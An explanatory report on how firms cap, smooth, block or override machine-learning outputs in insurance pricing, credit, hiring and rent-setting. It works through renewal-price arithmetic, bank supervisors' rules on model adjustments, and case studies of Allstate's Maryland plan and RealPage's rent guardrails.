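# Output caps and human overrides as safeguards on machine-learning decisions

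## Where caps, smoothing and human review act on a model's decision

Many firms use machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, to set prices, grant credit, screen job applicants and suspend accounts. Firms often cap the model's answer, move towards it in steps, or let an employee replace it with a different decision. These safeguards change the model's output but leave the model itself unchanged. A firm can instead build the limit into the model, through the data it learns from or the goal it is trained towards.

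Decisions of this sort are common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of responding firms already used AI. According to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making.

### One car-insurance renewal

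Suppose a driver paid £100 for last year's cover and the policy is about to renew.

The insurer starts with what the driver disclosed, what the firm has learnt since, and data it buys from credit agencies and other outside suppliers. Insurers' pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors, according to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the interim report of a study of home and motor insurance. Some factors relate to the risk of a claim, such as the policyholder's age, and others describe how the customer shops, such as browser type and the time of day. A firm can intervene at this point by refusing to use a factor, and a few insurers had changed or dropped factors that turned out to correlate with vulnerability. But a model without access to a protected attribute such as sex may still infer it from the other data, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues point out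 in *What is Fair?* (2023).

Next, one set of models predicts what the driver's claims will cost. Another set, the propensity models, predicts whether the driver will renew at a given price or buy add-ons. Most firms in the FCA's sample then added up the expected claims cost, their own expenses and a margin set for each customer. Only one firm applied the same margin to all its business. Suppose the models predict £110 in claims for this driver, expenses are £25, and the margin is £65 because the driver looks unlikely to leave. The total of £200 is the raw output, which is the figure before any cap, smoothing or human change. A firm could change the raw output by retraining the model, for instance with a penalty for unequal results between groups.

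Then a decision rule turns the raw output into a quote. *Cap & Trap and Alternatives in Price Discrimination* (Hirsh and Assa, 2020) gives the example of an insurer that lets a renewal price rise by at most 50% and fall by at most 20%. Under that rule, a raw output of £200 becomes a quote of £150. Since January 2022, insurers in Britain also may not charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. If a new customer with the same car and record would pay £145, our driver is quoted £145.

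The driver may ring up and object. In 2019 some insurers allowed front-line staff to offer a discount within tight limits. The computer system generated the discount from the renewal premium, the number of other products the customer held and the customer's "lifetime value", an estimate of future profit, so a human step can itself depend on model output. As a last resort, the driver can appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which takes complaints about insurance prices. The FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018) refers to examples that the service had published, along with its approach to settling these complaints. An appeal covers only customers who complain, so it leaves out those who never look at the price.

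The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to the whole price or only to the margin. If the £200 were instead made up of £165 in claims, £25 in expenses and £10 in margin, because the driver had crashed twice recently, the same cap would put the price £40 below cost. A driver whose raw output drops to £50 would still pay £80 because of the 20% floor. Hirsh and Assa warn that individuals can end up over- or undercharged for their risk in this way. A cap on the margin alone avoids this problem, and most firms in the FCA's sample capped margin, commission or something similar.

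### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The highest value a firm lets an output take, whatever the model produces | An insurer lets no renewal price rise by more than 50% in a year |
| Floor | The lowest value a firm lets an output take | A recruitment site keeps women's share of the top search results close to their share of qualified candidates, or above it |
| Smoothing | Moving an output only part of the way from its old value to the model's new one | An insurer moves a premium from £100 to £150 this year when the model's new figure is £200 |
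| Block | A rule that stops an output from taking effect | A payments firm bars its fraud model from suspending an account on one suspicious transaction |
| Override | A person's replacement of the model's output with another decision | A loan officer approves an applicant whom the credit model turned down |
| Built-in constraint | A limit on the model's design, training or optimisation, so that the model takes it into account | A lender trains its credit model with a penalty for unequal approval rates |

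Caps, floors, smoothing rules and blocks are output limits, rules that a firm applies to a model's output. They can harm customers as well as help them. Smoothing spares customers a sudden price rise, but it can also delay a price cut. Some insurers in the FCA's study that had decided to cut excessive margins spread the cuts over several renewals, partly to smooth the change, and their customers kept overpaying in the meantime.

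A human override occurs only when a person changes the model's decision. The Bank of England's survey *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for any system whose decisions take effect only after a person has reviewed or approved them, even if the reviewer approves everything. Human review and alerts to staff were the two most common safeguards in that survey. In 40% of uses, firms also had "guardrails" that automatically switched off the whole model if it produced undesired outputs.

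### Which results count as unethical

Unlawful discrimination is the most familiar concern. *When algorithms set your premium* (Huang, 2026) reports that two actuaries, Mallika Bender and David Schraub, distinguished three concepts at a workshop that June. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disproportionate impact means that a protected group pays more or less on average after controlling for risk. Proxy discrimination uses a neutral variable that stands in for a protected trait. Each has its own legal and technical remedies, and a gap in average prices does not show which of them, if any, is present. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) describes a review of car insurance by the District of Columbia's regulator. Black drivers paid higher premiums than white drivers, but the gap in insured losses was even larger,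 and the regulator concluded that the premium gap was not enough to establish bias.

Insurers can exploit customers who do not shop around without singling out a protected group. Most insurers in the FCA's 2019 sample raised their margin at successive renewals, a practice called price walking. Insurers often aimed the increases at customers less likely to switch. The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion in total by paying the average for their risk. In its consumer research, one in three people paying high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience.

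Charging customers more because they are desperate is a different wrong, since they may know that the price is bad. A driver who needs cover by tomorrow morning to keep a job will pay more than one with a month to look around. Insurers used credit search history and time of purchase, among other factors, to set final prices or margins. Either could act as a proxy for money trouble or urgency in a model without anyone at the firm intending it. Some insurers instead froze prices or waived fees when a change in personal circumstances left a customer temporarily in a weaker position.

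The remaining harm is a serious error about one person, such as a refused claim, a frozen account or a rejected job application. Leong and colleagues give a sample description of a claims-fraud model that flags the most suspicious 1% of claims. Of the flagged claims, 8% go on to a fraud investigation. Such a model may be well worth having, but the other 92% of flagged claims lead to no investigation, so it matters a great deal how the firm treats those customers in the meantime. It can immediately demand extra documents from every flagged customer, or first have someone check the reason for the flag.

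A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing about another. A cap on margins limits what an insurer can take from a loyal or desperate customer, but one group can still pay more than another below the cap. Equal average prices can also hide a harm. Huang points out that insurers can charge a lower-risk group that shops around less the same price as everyone else and earn a higher markup. No cap helps a person whose claim the fraud model has wrongly flagged, because that person needs someone with the time and authority to review the file.

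An accurate price isn't necessarily acceptable either. The European Union and several US states forbid insurers to set car premiums by gender, even where there are real differences in cost in the data. Leong and colleagues concede that this can seem unfair to an actuary, because some people then pay more than their expected losses and others less, but they hold that fairness is for society to decide and is not purely a mathematical idea. The propensity models are used partly to predict who will put up with a higher price, so greater accuracy lets a firm overcharge more precisely.

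### Why firms prefer limits outside the model

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) explains why LinkedIn's engineers added a re-ranking step to LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for people who are hiring. A model scores the candidates, and the re-ranking step then fills the results page one position at a time. If a gender is about to fall below its share of the qualified candidates, the step picks the highest-scoring candidate of that gender. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring candidate whose gender has not yet reached its maximum.

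The LinkedIn engineers liked putting the limit outside the model for practical reasons. It works with any scoring model, and they could build it as a separate component with little change to existing systems. It runs last, after other business rules such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. They also found the requirement simple to explain, which helps when lawyers, product managers and press officers all have to agree. Their colleagues Nandy and DiCiccio (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, likewise stress that such methods leave the training process unchanged and suit virtually any model. The LinkedIn team called the limit a "fail-safe" that complements work on the model itself.

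By 2019 insurers were using the same kind of tool, constraints on renewal prices, as their main response to complaints about price walking. Hirsh and Assa explain that insurers also have commercial reasons to limit price changes. Customers who get a steep increase complain or leave, and those who get a steep cut may conclude that they overpaid last year. Price cuts also do little to keep customers, so a floor under renewal prices tends to pay for itself.

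### With the safeguard and without it

Speed and convenience are reasons to install a safeguard, but testing whether it works requires comparing outcomes with and without it. A safeguard is cosmetic if removing it would leave harmful outcomes about as frequent and severe as before, however much effort goes into running it. The simplest example is a cap set so high that no price ever reaches it.

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of Recruiter's users and the model's own ranking to the other half. The share of searches with gender-representative results was 95% with re-ranking and 33% without it. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly. The re-ranking step enforces representative results, so the higher share shows only that it changed what recruiters saw. The published figures do not show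 whether recruiters contacted or hired more women, which a firm worried about unequal hiring would have to measure.

Where a firm or regulator cannot randomise, comparing results before and after a change can be badly misleading, as the British rule on renewal prices shows. After the rule took effect, average motor premiums rose by £111.14 for new customers and by £22.71 for existing ones, but inflation was also pushing prices up. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, an FCA study, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) estimated what would have happened without the FCA's reforms, of which the rule was the central part. They found that the reforms had lowered motor prices by an average of £6.63 per policy. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, but caution that their method may have missed a small one.

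Records of activity are a poor substitute for either comparison. Sperrin's *Consumer Duty* describes an FCA review of how firms check that their customers get good outcomes. Many firms cited the data and metrics they collect, which are not in themselves evidence of good outcomes. Sign-offs have the same defect, because a reviewer who approves every decision leaves as complete a log as one who reads each file. At the US health insurer Cigna, a system that checked claims against coverage criteria generated over 300,000 denials in two months. According to Huang's account, physicians spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one, or about 100 hours in total. Even a physician's approval on every denial would not be evidence that the review had any effect. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many denials the physicians reversed and how many they should have reversed.

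## Setting a cap, a floor or a smoothing rule

A cap and a floor together take one line of arithmetic, which programmers call clipping:

output = max(lower, min(model price, upper))

The model price is the raw output. The inner step caps the price by taking the smaller of the model price and the upper limit. The outer step sets a floor by taking the larger of that result and the lower limit. A model price between the two limits is unchanged.

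In the earlier renewal example, Hirsh and Assa's limits of +50% and −20% on a £100 premium allow a new premium between £80 and £150, so a proposed premium of £200 becomes £150 and one of £50 becomes £80.

Each year the insurer recalculates both limits from the price the customer last paid. If the model keeps producing £50, the customer pays £80 at the first renewal, £64 at the second and £51.20 at the third. By the fourth, the lower limit has dropped to £40.96, so the customer pays £50. The overpayments of £30, £14 and £1.20 total £45.20, most of a year's premium at the model's price. Halving the price therefore takes four renewals, but doubling it takes only two. A customer with a model price of £200 pays £150 at the first renewal and £200 at the second, because the upper limit is then £225.

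The lower limit also prolongs the effect of mistakes. Suppose a data error raises a model price from £100 to £200 for a single year, and the cap holds the bill to £150. The insurer then fixes the error, but the lower limit keeps the next bill at £120 before the price returns to £100. The error costs the customer £70 in total, £20 more than it would have without the lower limit.

According to Hirsh and Assa, insurers pick the percentages by considering how renewal rates respond to price, what customers expect, what profit or loss is acceptable on a policy, what the rest of the market charges and what the underwriter thinks. They found no published account of the method and drew on conversations with actuaries and other insurance professionals. Most of these considerations are commercial. A firm that wants to prevent harm would need a different starting point, perhaps the largest rise that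 a household on a tight budget could afford. It could then apply the proposed limit to last year's raw outputs to see how often the limit would have changed a price.

### Smoothing

Clipping works badly when the insurer keeps revising its rates, because the model price moves again before the customer has reached it. Hirsh and Assa warn of a never-ending cycle. They propose a smoothing rule instead:

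new price = λ × old price + (1 − λ) × model price

The number λ (lambda) is the weight on the old price. At λ = 0 the customer pays the model price at once, and at λ = 1 the price never changes. Insurers do something similar when they introduce "hybrid" rates midway between the old and new ones.

To choose λ, Hirsh and Assa look for the new price P that makes this sum as small as possible:

(P − model price)² + β(P − old price)²

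The first term grows as P moves away from the model price, and the second grows as P moves away from the old price. The number β (beta) sets how much the insurer cares about the second relative to the first. At the minimum the slope of the sum with respect to P is zero, which gives

(P − model price) + β(P − old price) = 0

Collecting the terms in P gives (1 + β)P = model price + β × old price. Dividing by 1 + β gives the weight on the old price, λ = β/(1 + β).

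Hirsh and Assa tried β at 0.1, 1 and 10, which correspond to λ of about 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91. A customer who paid £100 last year and whose model price is now £200 would pay £190.91, £150 or £109.09 at the first renewal. The table compares λ = 0.5 with the clip for a customer who paid £100 last year and whose model price then stays constant.

| Renewal | Model price £200, clipped | Model price £200, smoothed | Model price £50, clipped | Model price £50, smoothed |
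|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £150 | £150 | £80 | £75 |
| Second | £200 | £175 | £64 | £62.50 |
| Third | £200 | £187.50 | £51.20 | £56.25 |
| Fourth | £200 | £193.75 | £50 | £53.13 |
| Total gap from the model price, over all years | £50 under | £100 under | £45.20 over | £50 over |

The smoothed price gets closer to the target price each year but never reaches it. Each year the remaining gap is λ times the previous one, so the gaps add up to the original gap multiplied by λ + λ² + λ³ and so on. That series sums to λ/(1 − λ), which is β, so β is the total amount a customer will over- or underpay, measured in multiples of the original gap. Anyone proposing a large β should have to consider that total first. At β = 10, a customer whose price ought to fall from £100 to £50 would eventually overpay by £500 in total.

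Smoothing also reduces every price change, including small ones. A customer due a rise to £110 pays £110 under the clip and £105 under the smoothing rule. Smoothing sets no maximum, so if a fault in the data produces a model price of £2,000, the customer pays £150 under the clip and £1,050 under the smoothing rule. A firm worried about rare, extreme outputs needs a clip, though it can smooth the price before clipping it.

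Hirsh and Assa suggest that an insurer can make its pricing less discriminatory towards loyal customers by setting β to the number of loyal customers divided by the number of potential new ones. With 80 loyal and 20 new customers, β is 4, λ is 0.8 and the customer moving from £100 towards £200 pays £120. Inverting the ratio, which they call discriminatory smoothing, raises that customer's price to £180. But the first setting favours loyal customers only when prices are rising. If the model price is £50 instead, a loyal customer pays £90 under the first setting and £60 under the discriminatory one. They tested the rule on simulated losses, not on real customers. Their full version also requires the smoothed price to keep expected claims below a target share of premiums, usually 60%, so a large enough rise in claims costs would push prices up despite the smoothing.

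### Who pays for a cap

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who each paid £100 last year. Its model now prices ten of them at £200 and the other 90 at £100, and the insurer needs the full £11,000 to cover its costs. If it caps increases at 20%, the ten pay £120 each, or £1,200 in total, and the other 90 pay £9,000. That leaves the insurer £800 short. If it spreads the shortfall over the 90 customers below the cap, each of them pays an extra £8.89.

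Tightening the cap raises the price for everyone else until the insurer can no longer cover its costs. At 10%, all 100 customers have to pay the same £110. At 5%, the insurer can collect at most £10,500, which is less than its costs. Hirsh and Assa's model includes a check for this kind of contradiction, which they call the feasibility condition.

The insurer could also take the £800 out of its profit, or stop offering renewals to the ten. The fair choice depends on why the model priced them at £200. If they are more likely to crash, somebody has to pay for their claims. If the model priced them higher because it predicts they won't shop around, the extra £800 was never needed for claims, and the insurer has no good reason to collect it from anyone.

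Competition makes the subsidy harder to sustain. Suppose a rival also has 100 customers, but only one of them would be charged £200 without the cap. The rival needs £80 from the other 99, or 81p each. An ordinary driver now pays £108.89 at the first insurer and £100.81 at the second, for the same risk and under the same cap. Some will switch, leaving the first insurer with fewer people to share the shortfall.

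In *Potential Unintended Impacts of Bias Mitigation in a Competitive Insurance Market*, Wang and Chen (2025) divided 1.5 million simulated records among three insurers with different mixes of risk. They found that capping the influence of one rating factor can lead insurers to charge different premiums for similar risks. Every factor in the simulation has only two values and every claim costs the same, so the result is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it would be.

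Michigan had tried such a cap on real insurers. State law required an insurer's lowest territorial rate to be at least 45% of its highest, and each territory's rate to be at least 90% of the rate in an adjacent territory. If the highest rate was $1,000, the lowest had to be at least $450, and the rate in any territory next to the most expensive one had to be at least $900. Insurers with many customers in costly urban areas complained that they could not charge enough there, and so could not offer competitive rates elsewhere. They had an interest in saying so, but the complaint follows from the arithmetic. The legislature suspended the restrictions from 1986 to 1992.

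A cap may raise prices for a group that the regulator also wants to protect. Wang and Chen give the example of credit-based insurance scores, which regulators often restrict because racial minorities tend to have lower scores. Older people may tend to have higher scores, so a cap that narrows the price gap for racial minorities can raise prices for older people.

### Choosing the form of the limit

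A relative limit of 20% allows a £100 policy to rise by £20 and a £2,000 policy to rise by £400. An absolute limit of £50 protects both household budgets equally, but it lets the £100 policy rise by half. Inflation also makes the absolute limit tighter every year unless someone updates it.

A relative limit also needs a starting point, and last year's price is often a poor one. Two drivers might have the same risk and the same model price of £120, but one paid £100 last year while the other paid £200 because the insurer had kept raising its margin over a decade. Under limits of +50% and −20%, the first driver pays £120 immediately. The second pays £160, then £128, then £120, overpaying by another £48 because the limit is measured from a price that already included an overcharge. Measuring it from the expected cost of claims, or from the price for an equivalent new customer, avoids this. Michigan's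 rule compared each price with other customers' prices instead of the customer's own history.

Whether to limit movement in one direction or both depends on who needs protecting. A customer facing a price rise needs only the upper limit. The lower limit on price mostly protects the insurer's revenue, and an insurer can make it much tighter than the upper one, as Allstate proposed to do in Maryland. An insurer might reply that delayed cuts help to pay for capped rises, which is true, but it means that customers who have just become cheaper to insure pay for those who have become more expensive. Suppose twenty customers each pay £100 and prices can move by at most 20% either way. If ten are due to pay £200, capping them at £120 leaves a shortfall of £800. If the other ten are due to pay £50, keeping them at £80 covers £300 of it. With a credit limit the directions are reversed, because a sudden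 cut hurts the borrower and the lower limit protects against it.

A cap on each decision can still allow a large total rise, because the increases compound. With a cap of 20% a year, a price of £100 can reach £248.83 after five renewals. The problem gets worse the more often the model runs. Rent-setting software such as RealPage's can recommend new prices daily, and a cap of 1% a day would still allow a rise of about 35% in 30 days. A cumulative limit, such as 30% over any three years, prevents this, but the firm has to store each customer's price history and decide what happens when the customer changes car or moves house.

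The computer can automatically clip an output that crosses the limit, or hold it until a person has looked at it. Clipping is quick and treats everyone alike, but it can hide a fault. If a model price of £2,000 is clipped to £150, it looks like an ordinary renewal, and nobody checks for the bad data behind it. Referral is slow. An insurer with a million renewals, 2% of them outside the limits, would have 20,000 files to read, which at ten minutes each is over 3,300 hours of work. A sensible compromise is to clip every output that crosses the limit and refer only the most extreme cases. Clipping doesn't work when the decision is whether to suspend an account, because there is no halfway value, so the firm has to block the decision or refer it.

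*Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks and now calls AI "super intelligence". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework separates human-in-the-loop approval from human-on-the-loop control, where someone monitors the system and has the practical ability to step in. Banks may choose between them based on the possible consequences, the volume of decisions and how easily they can reverse one. By that standard, an insurer can usually clip a renewal price without prior approval and refund any mistake, whereas a bank may need a person to approve freezing an account.

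### Keeping the raw output

Under any of these rules, a firm should store the model's raw output as well as the final one. If it keeps only the final price of £80, it cannot distinguish a customer whose model price was £80 from one whose model price was £50. It cannot calculate the £45.20 overpayment, the £800 shortfall or how often the cap changed anything. It also cannot check the model properly, because clipping hides any absurd prices the model has started to produce. The firm needs the final price too, since that is the price customers accepted or refused.

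Dataiku's *Prediction Overrides*, a manual page for a commercial modelling tool, describes a simple way to set an output limit, in which the user writes a condition and an outcome. (Dataiku calls the limit an "override", though it is an automatic rule.) For a model that predicts a number, the outcome is a range, and the software clips the prediction to it. For each scored case, the software also records whether a rule matched, which rule applied, the raw result, and whether the prediction changed.

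A rule can match many more decisions than it changes. For example, a rule that limits renewal prices to between £80 and £150 matches every renewal, including one the model prices at £120, which the rule leaves unchanged. A firm that counted matches would report that its safeguard had applied to 100% of customers, even if it had not changed a single price.

According to the manual, when several rules match the same case, only the first one applies, so a loose general limit placed above a strict limit for vulnerable customers would switch the strict one off. The software also computes the model's performance figures after applying the rules. Those figures are useful for judging the combined system, but a good score might come from a weak model held within tight limits. Comparing the model's raw results with what actually happened would show how well it performs without the rules.

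### How bank supervisors treat changes to outputs

Banks have long adjusted model results by hand, and their supervisors have written more about how to control this than most other regulators have. In Britain the main text is *Model risk management principles for banks*, published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The principles took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks, building societies and large investment firms that have, or are seeking, approval to use internal models (Forvis Mazars, *Model risk management*).

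The PRA uses the term post-model adjustment for any overlay, override or other change to a model's output that makes up for risks the model does not adequately reflect. A bank might, for example, raise a model's forecast of loan losses because the data contain no recession. The PRA's policy statement *PS6/23* acknowledges that such adjustments are an important tool for managing risk, but it expects the bank to write down why it is making the adjustment, how it calculates the amount and when it will reduce or remove it. Senior managers or a committee must approve adjustments to important models, and someone independent must review all adjustments, in more depth where more is at stake. Reports to decision-makers must show the results with and without the adjustment, so the bank needs to keep the raw output.

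A rule that automatically clips outputs may be too simple to count as a model under the PRA's principles. The PRA still expects sound, clearly documented controls over such rules, and asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the principles where a rule is complex and materially affects business decisions.

The PRA also says that a bank that keeps correcting the same weakness should ask whether the model itself is at fault and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. Its *Input and Output Overrides* requires institutions to limit how often and how far staff change a model's inputs and outputs. If the changes are frequent and material, the institution must stop regarding the model as fit for purpose and must recalibrate or replace it.

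American guidance used to make a similar point. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides turned out, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same text in 2017. According to the copy posted by the FDIC (2024), a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its results. The guidance also advised banks that adjusted a model to test both the original and adjusted forecasts against real outcomes, and warned that staff are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. At an insurer, staff would probably complain about prices that are too low well before they complained about prices that are too high.

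The same guidance warned that a cap set at a high point in the model's own range of results may not be cautious if the model has misjudged the whole range. For example, a cap at the 99th percentile of the model's prices, which only 1% of them exceed, does not help if the prices are too high for everybody.

The three agencies withdrew that guidance on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), mentions overlays and adjustments only briefly, as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected, and does not discuss tracking overrides. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI, AI agents or simple rule-based processes, which would include most clips. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe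 practices or breaches of the law. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The OCC (2026) notes in its November framework that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agents, and that the framework is more relevant to generative models and agents. The framework therefore does not restore the old advice for ordinary credit models. According to Morrison Foerster, it also sets no expectations for banks. A US bank that wants a detailed procedure for overrides would do better to borrow the PRA's or keep following the 2011 text voluntarily.

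Supervisors wrote these rules mainly to correct inaccurate models, so designers should be careful about applying them to limits with an ethical purpose. If staff keep correcting a forecast of loan losses, the forecast is probably bad. But a propensity model may constantly hit a cap on margins because its predictions are good, and in that case the firm would need to change the model's purpose.

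## What caps have done to insurance premiums, rents and fares

### Allstate's plan for Maryland

In 2013 the car insurer Allstate told Maryland regulators that, according to its new risk model, nearly all its customers there were paying the wrong price. It asked to move them gradually towards the new prices. In response to the regulators' questions, Allstate sent figures for 92,792 policyholders showing what each paid for six months, the price the new model calculated, and what Allstate proposed to charge. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed these figures with Consumer Reports in 2020.

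The plan limited price changes unevenly. About 52.5% of customers were due a cut, but none would have received more than 0.5% off. Another 45.5% would have faced a rise of no more than about 5%, although the median rise they were due was 21.8%. The other 2%, or 1,831 customers, would have faced rises of 9.5% to 20%. These customers all already paid at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median premium.

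Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County were each due a premium increase of just under 22%. Allstate would have raised one man's premium of $2,617.42 by $522.45 (20.0%) and the other's premium of $814.48 by $39.17 (4.8%). The man with the more expensive policy would have paid over nine-tenths of the increase he was due, and the other man less than a quarter.

The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. By Allstate's own calculations, the man with the expensive policy would still have paid about $45 less than the new model's price, so the plan did not overcharge him. But it gave him much less relief than it gave another driver due the same percentage rise.

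Customers who were due a cut had a stronger complaint. They were due a median cut of $150.04, but Allstate proposed a median cut of $1.92. One man was paying $6,149.75 when the new model's price was $1,795.52, and the plan would have saved him $5.83. Even if Allstate had cut his premium by the full 0.5% every six months, it would have taken about 123 years to reach the new price. The Markup calculated that customers across Maryland would have lost more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months.

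Allstate set each customer's step with propensity models, which it called retention models. They used dozens of variables, and the table of adjustments ran to 1,101 pages. Yet the analysts could use a decision tree, which sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which customers would get a cut, a small rise or a large rise. A tree only three levels deep put 99.69% of the policies kept back for testing in the right category. For customers due a large rise, the most important factor was how much they already paid. The $1,883.97 threshold comes from this analysis and may not have been an explicit rule at Allstate, since 200 customers who seemed to qualify for a large rise would have received only about 5%.

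Men and customers aged 41 to 62 were over-represented among those facing large rises. So were people in zip codes where at least 75% of residents were not white, although the records did not give individuals' race. Customers aged 63 or over were the most likely to be due a cut, so the limit on cuts affected them most.

Allstate said that it wanted to avoid "extreme premium changes" that might drive customers away. Its lawyer told regulators in a letter that the method replaced an ad hoc practice with a consistent mathematical one. Avoiding price shocks is a fair reason to cap rises at 5%, but a poor reason to limit cuts to 0.5%. Hirsh and Assa pointed out that a steep cut can make customers suspect they overpaid the year before, but these customers had in fact overpaid. A likelier explanation is that the withheld cuts would have helped make up for the revenue lost by capping rises.

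Years later, defending a related plan in Georgia, Allstate argued that its changes did no harm because they were revenue neutral, meaning that premium increases and cuts balanced out. Revenue neutrality only describes the insurer's total income, so a revenue-neutral plan can still leave one man overpaying by $4,348 every six months while thousands of others underpay.

Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014. In its letter, the regulator objected to the limits because they did not cap rises equally for customers with similar risks. Allstate says it withdrew the filing, and the public record shows this, but a spokesperson for the regulator said the company did so only after receiving the denial. Allstate also called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect. By 2020, Allstate's filings in at least ten other states had mentioned retention models. None of those filings included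 prices for individual customers, so outsiders could not check whether the limits were as lopsided as those proposed in Maryland.

### RealPage's guardrails

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025, including Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units. The central accusation was that competing landlords fed confidential data into shared software, which helped align their rents. The Department also objected to "guardrails", rules that changed the recommendations of two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes four of these guardrails.

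The hard floor prevented the software from recommending a rent below the lowest in the local market, net of discounts and after some smoothing. The software calculated that minimum partly from competitors' confidential data. Such a floor tends to keep the lowest rent from falling. If the cheapest of five similar buildings charges $1,900 and all five landlords use the software, none of them will get a recommendation below $1,900, so the market minimum can fall only if one of them rejects the software's advice.

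Revenue protection applied when the software predicted too little demand to fill all the apartments a landlord wanted to let. The software reduced the target number of leases instead of recommending a lower rent, then looked for the most profitable rent for the smaller number. Say a landlord has ten empty apartments and could fill all ten at $1,800 a month or eight at $1,900. If the hard floor is $1,900, the software cuts the target to eight and recommends $1,900. The landlord collects $15,200 a month instead of $18,000, and two apartments stay empty.

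Sold-out mode applied once a landlord had reached its target for a type of apartment, even if some units were still vacant. The software then recommended the highest rent that competitors charged, however low the previous rent had been. An earlier version had used 95% of the highest rent the property itself had recently achieved. According to the Department, RealPage switched to competitors' rents in 2022 and later at least considered changing the rule again because it caused large and erratic increases.

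The governor compared each day's best price with the previous day's. If the new price was expected to bring in more revenue, the software recommended it. If it was expected to bring in less, the software recommended the recent average instead of the price it had calculated. With a recent average of $2,000, for example, the software might tell a landlord to charge $2,040 on a good day but $2,000 on a bad day, when it had calculated $1,960.

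The Department called these rules "one-way ratchets" because they raised recommendations or limited cuts but rarely did the reverse. In a footnote, it noted an exception in which AIRM sometimes capped a recommended rise at 5%. Repeated rises under such a cap can still compound.

In June 2023 a landlord with many empty units in the busy summer season complained to RealPage that the software was not lowering rents by much, and said "something in your model is broken". RealPage explained that, according to the model, letting fewer units at higher prices would bring in more revenue. In 2022 an adviser had told another landlord how to work around the software's revenue protection, since there was no way to turn it off.

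These complaints can support either side. If the forecasts were right that lower rents would attract few extra tenants, keeping rents up may have been good advice for each landlord individually. But a landlord with vacant units would normally undercut its neighbours to win tenants, and every landlord collects more if none of them does this. The Department argued that the guardrails discouraged undercutting. No trial tested that argument, and a description of the rules does not show how much they raised rents.

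RealPage settled with the Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Its lawyer said the company's past use of landlords' data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and that landlords were never obliged to follow its recommendations. The Department countered that RealPage made recommendations easier to accept than to reject and encouraged landlords to accept them automatically.

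The settlement kept the guardrails but changed how they may work. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the old software had a hard floor but a "soft ceiling": it could recommend rents above the top of the market but not below the bottom. RealPage must now let recommended rents go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling, and each landlord must choose that percentage. With a floor of $1,900, a ceiling of $2,400 and a margin of 5%, recommendations could range from $1,805 to $2,520. RealPage also may not artificially reduce the target number of leases or use competitors' data in sold-out mode.

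Symmetry alone would not have helped renters much, because a landlord may set the margin at zero, which restores the hard floor but also hardens the ceiling. The change to the data is probably more important. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential figures to calculate a rent, so landlords' floors should no longer depend on what their rivals privately charge. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the terms last for seven years unless the Department ends them after four.

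A federal judge in North Carolina has approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 19 May 2026). Earlier in May, the department defended the settlement in court against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). The approval does not end the dispute with the states. North Carolina told WSOC-TV that its case was still active, and a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

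The same court had approved the Department's settlement with Greystar on 2 March (Fowler (2026), in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Greystar may no longer use rent-setting software that relies on competitors' sensitive data. It also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements totaling nearly $360 million in those cases (Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

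### Britain's rule on renewal prices

The FCA's rule ties the renewal price to the new-customer price but does not limit how far a premium may rise, because the insurer sets the new-customer price. An insurer can therefore comply by charging loyal customers less, charging new customers more, or both.

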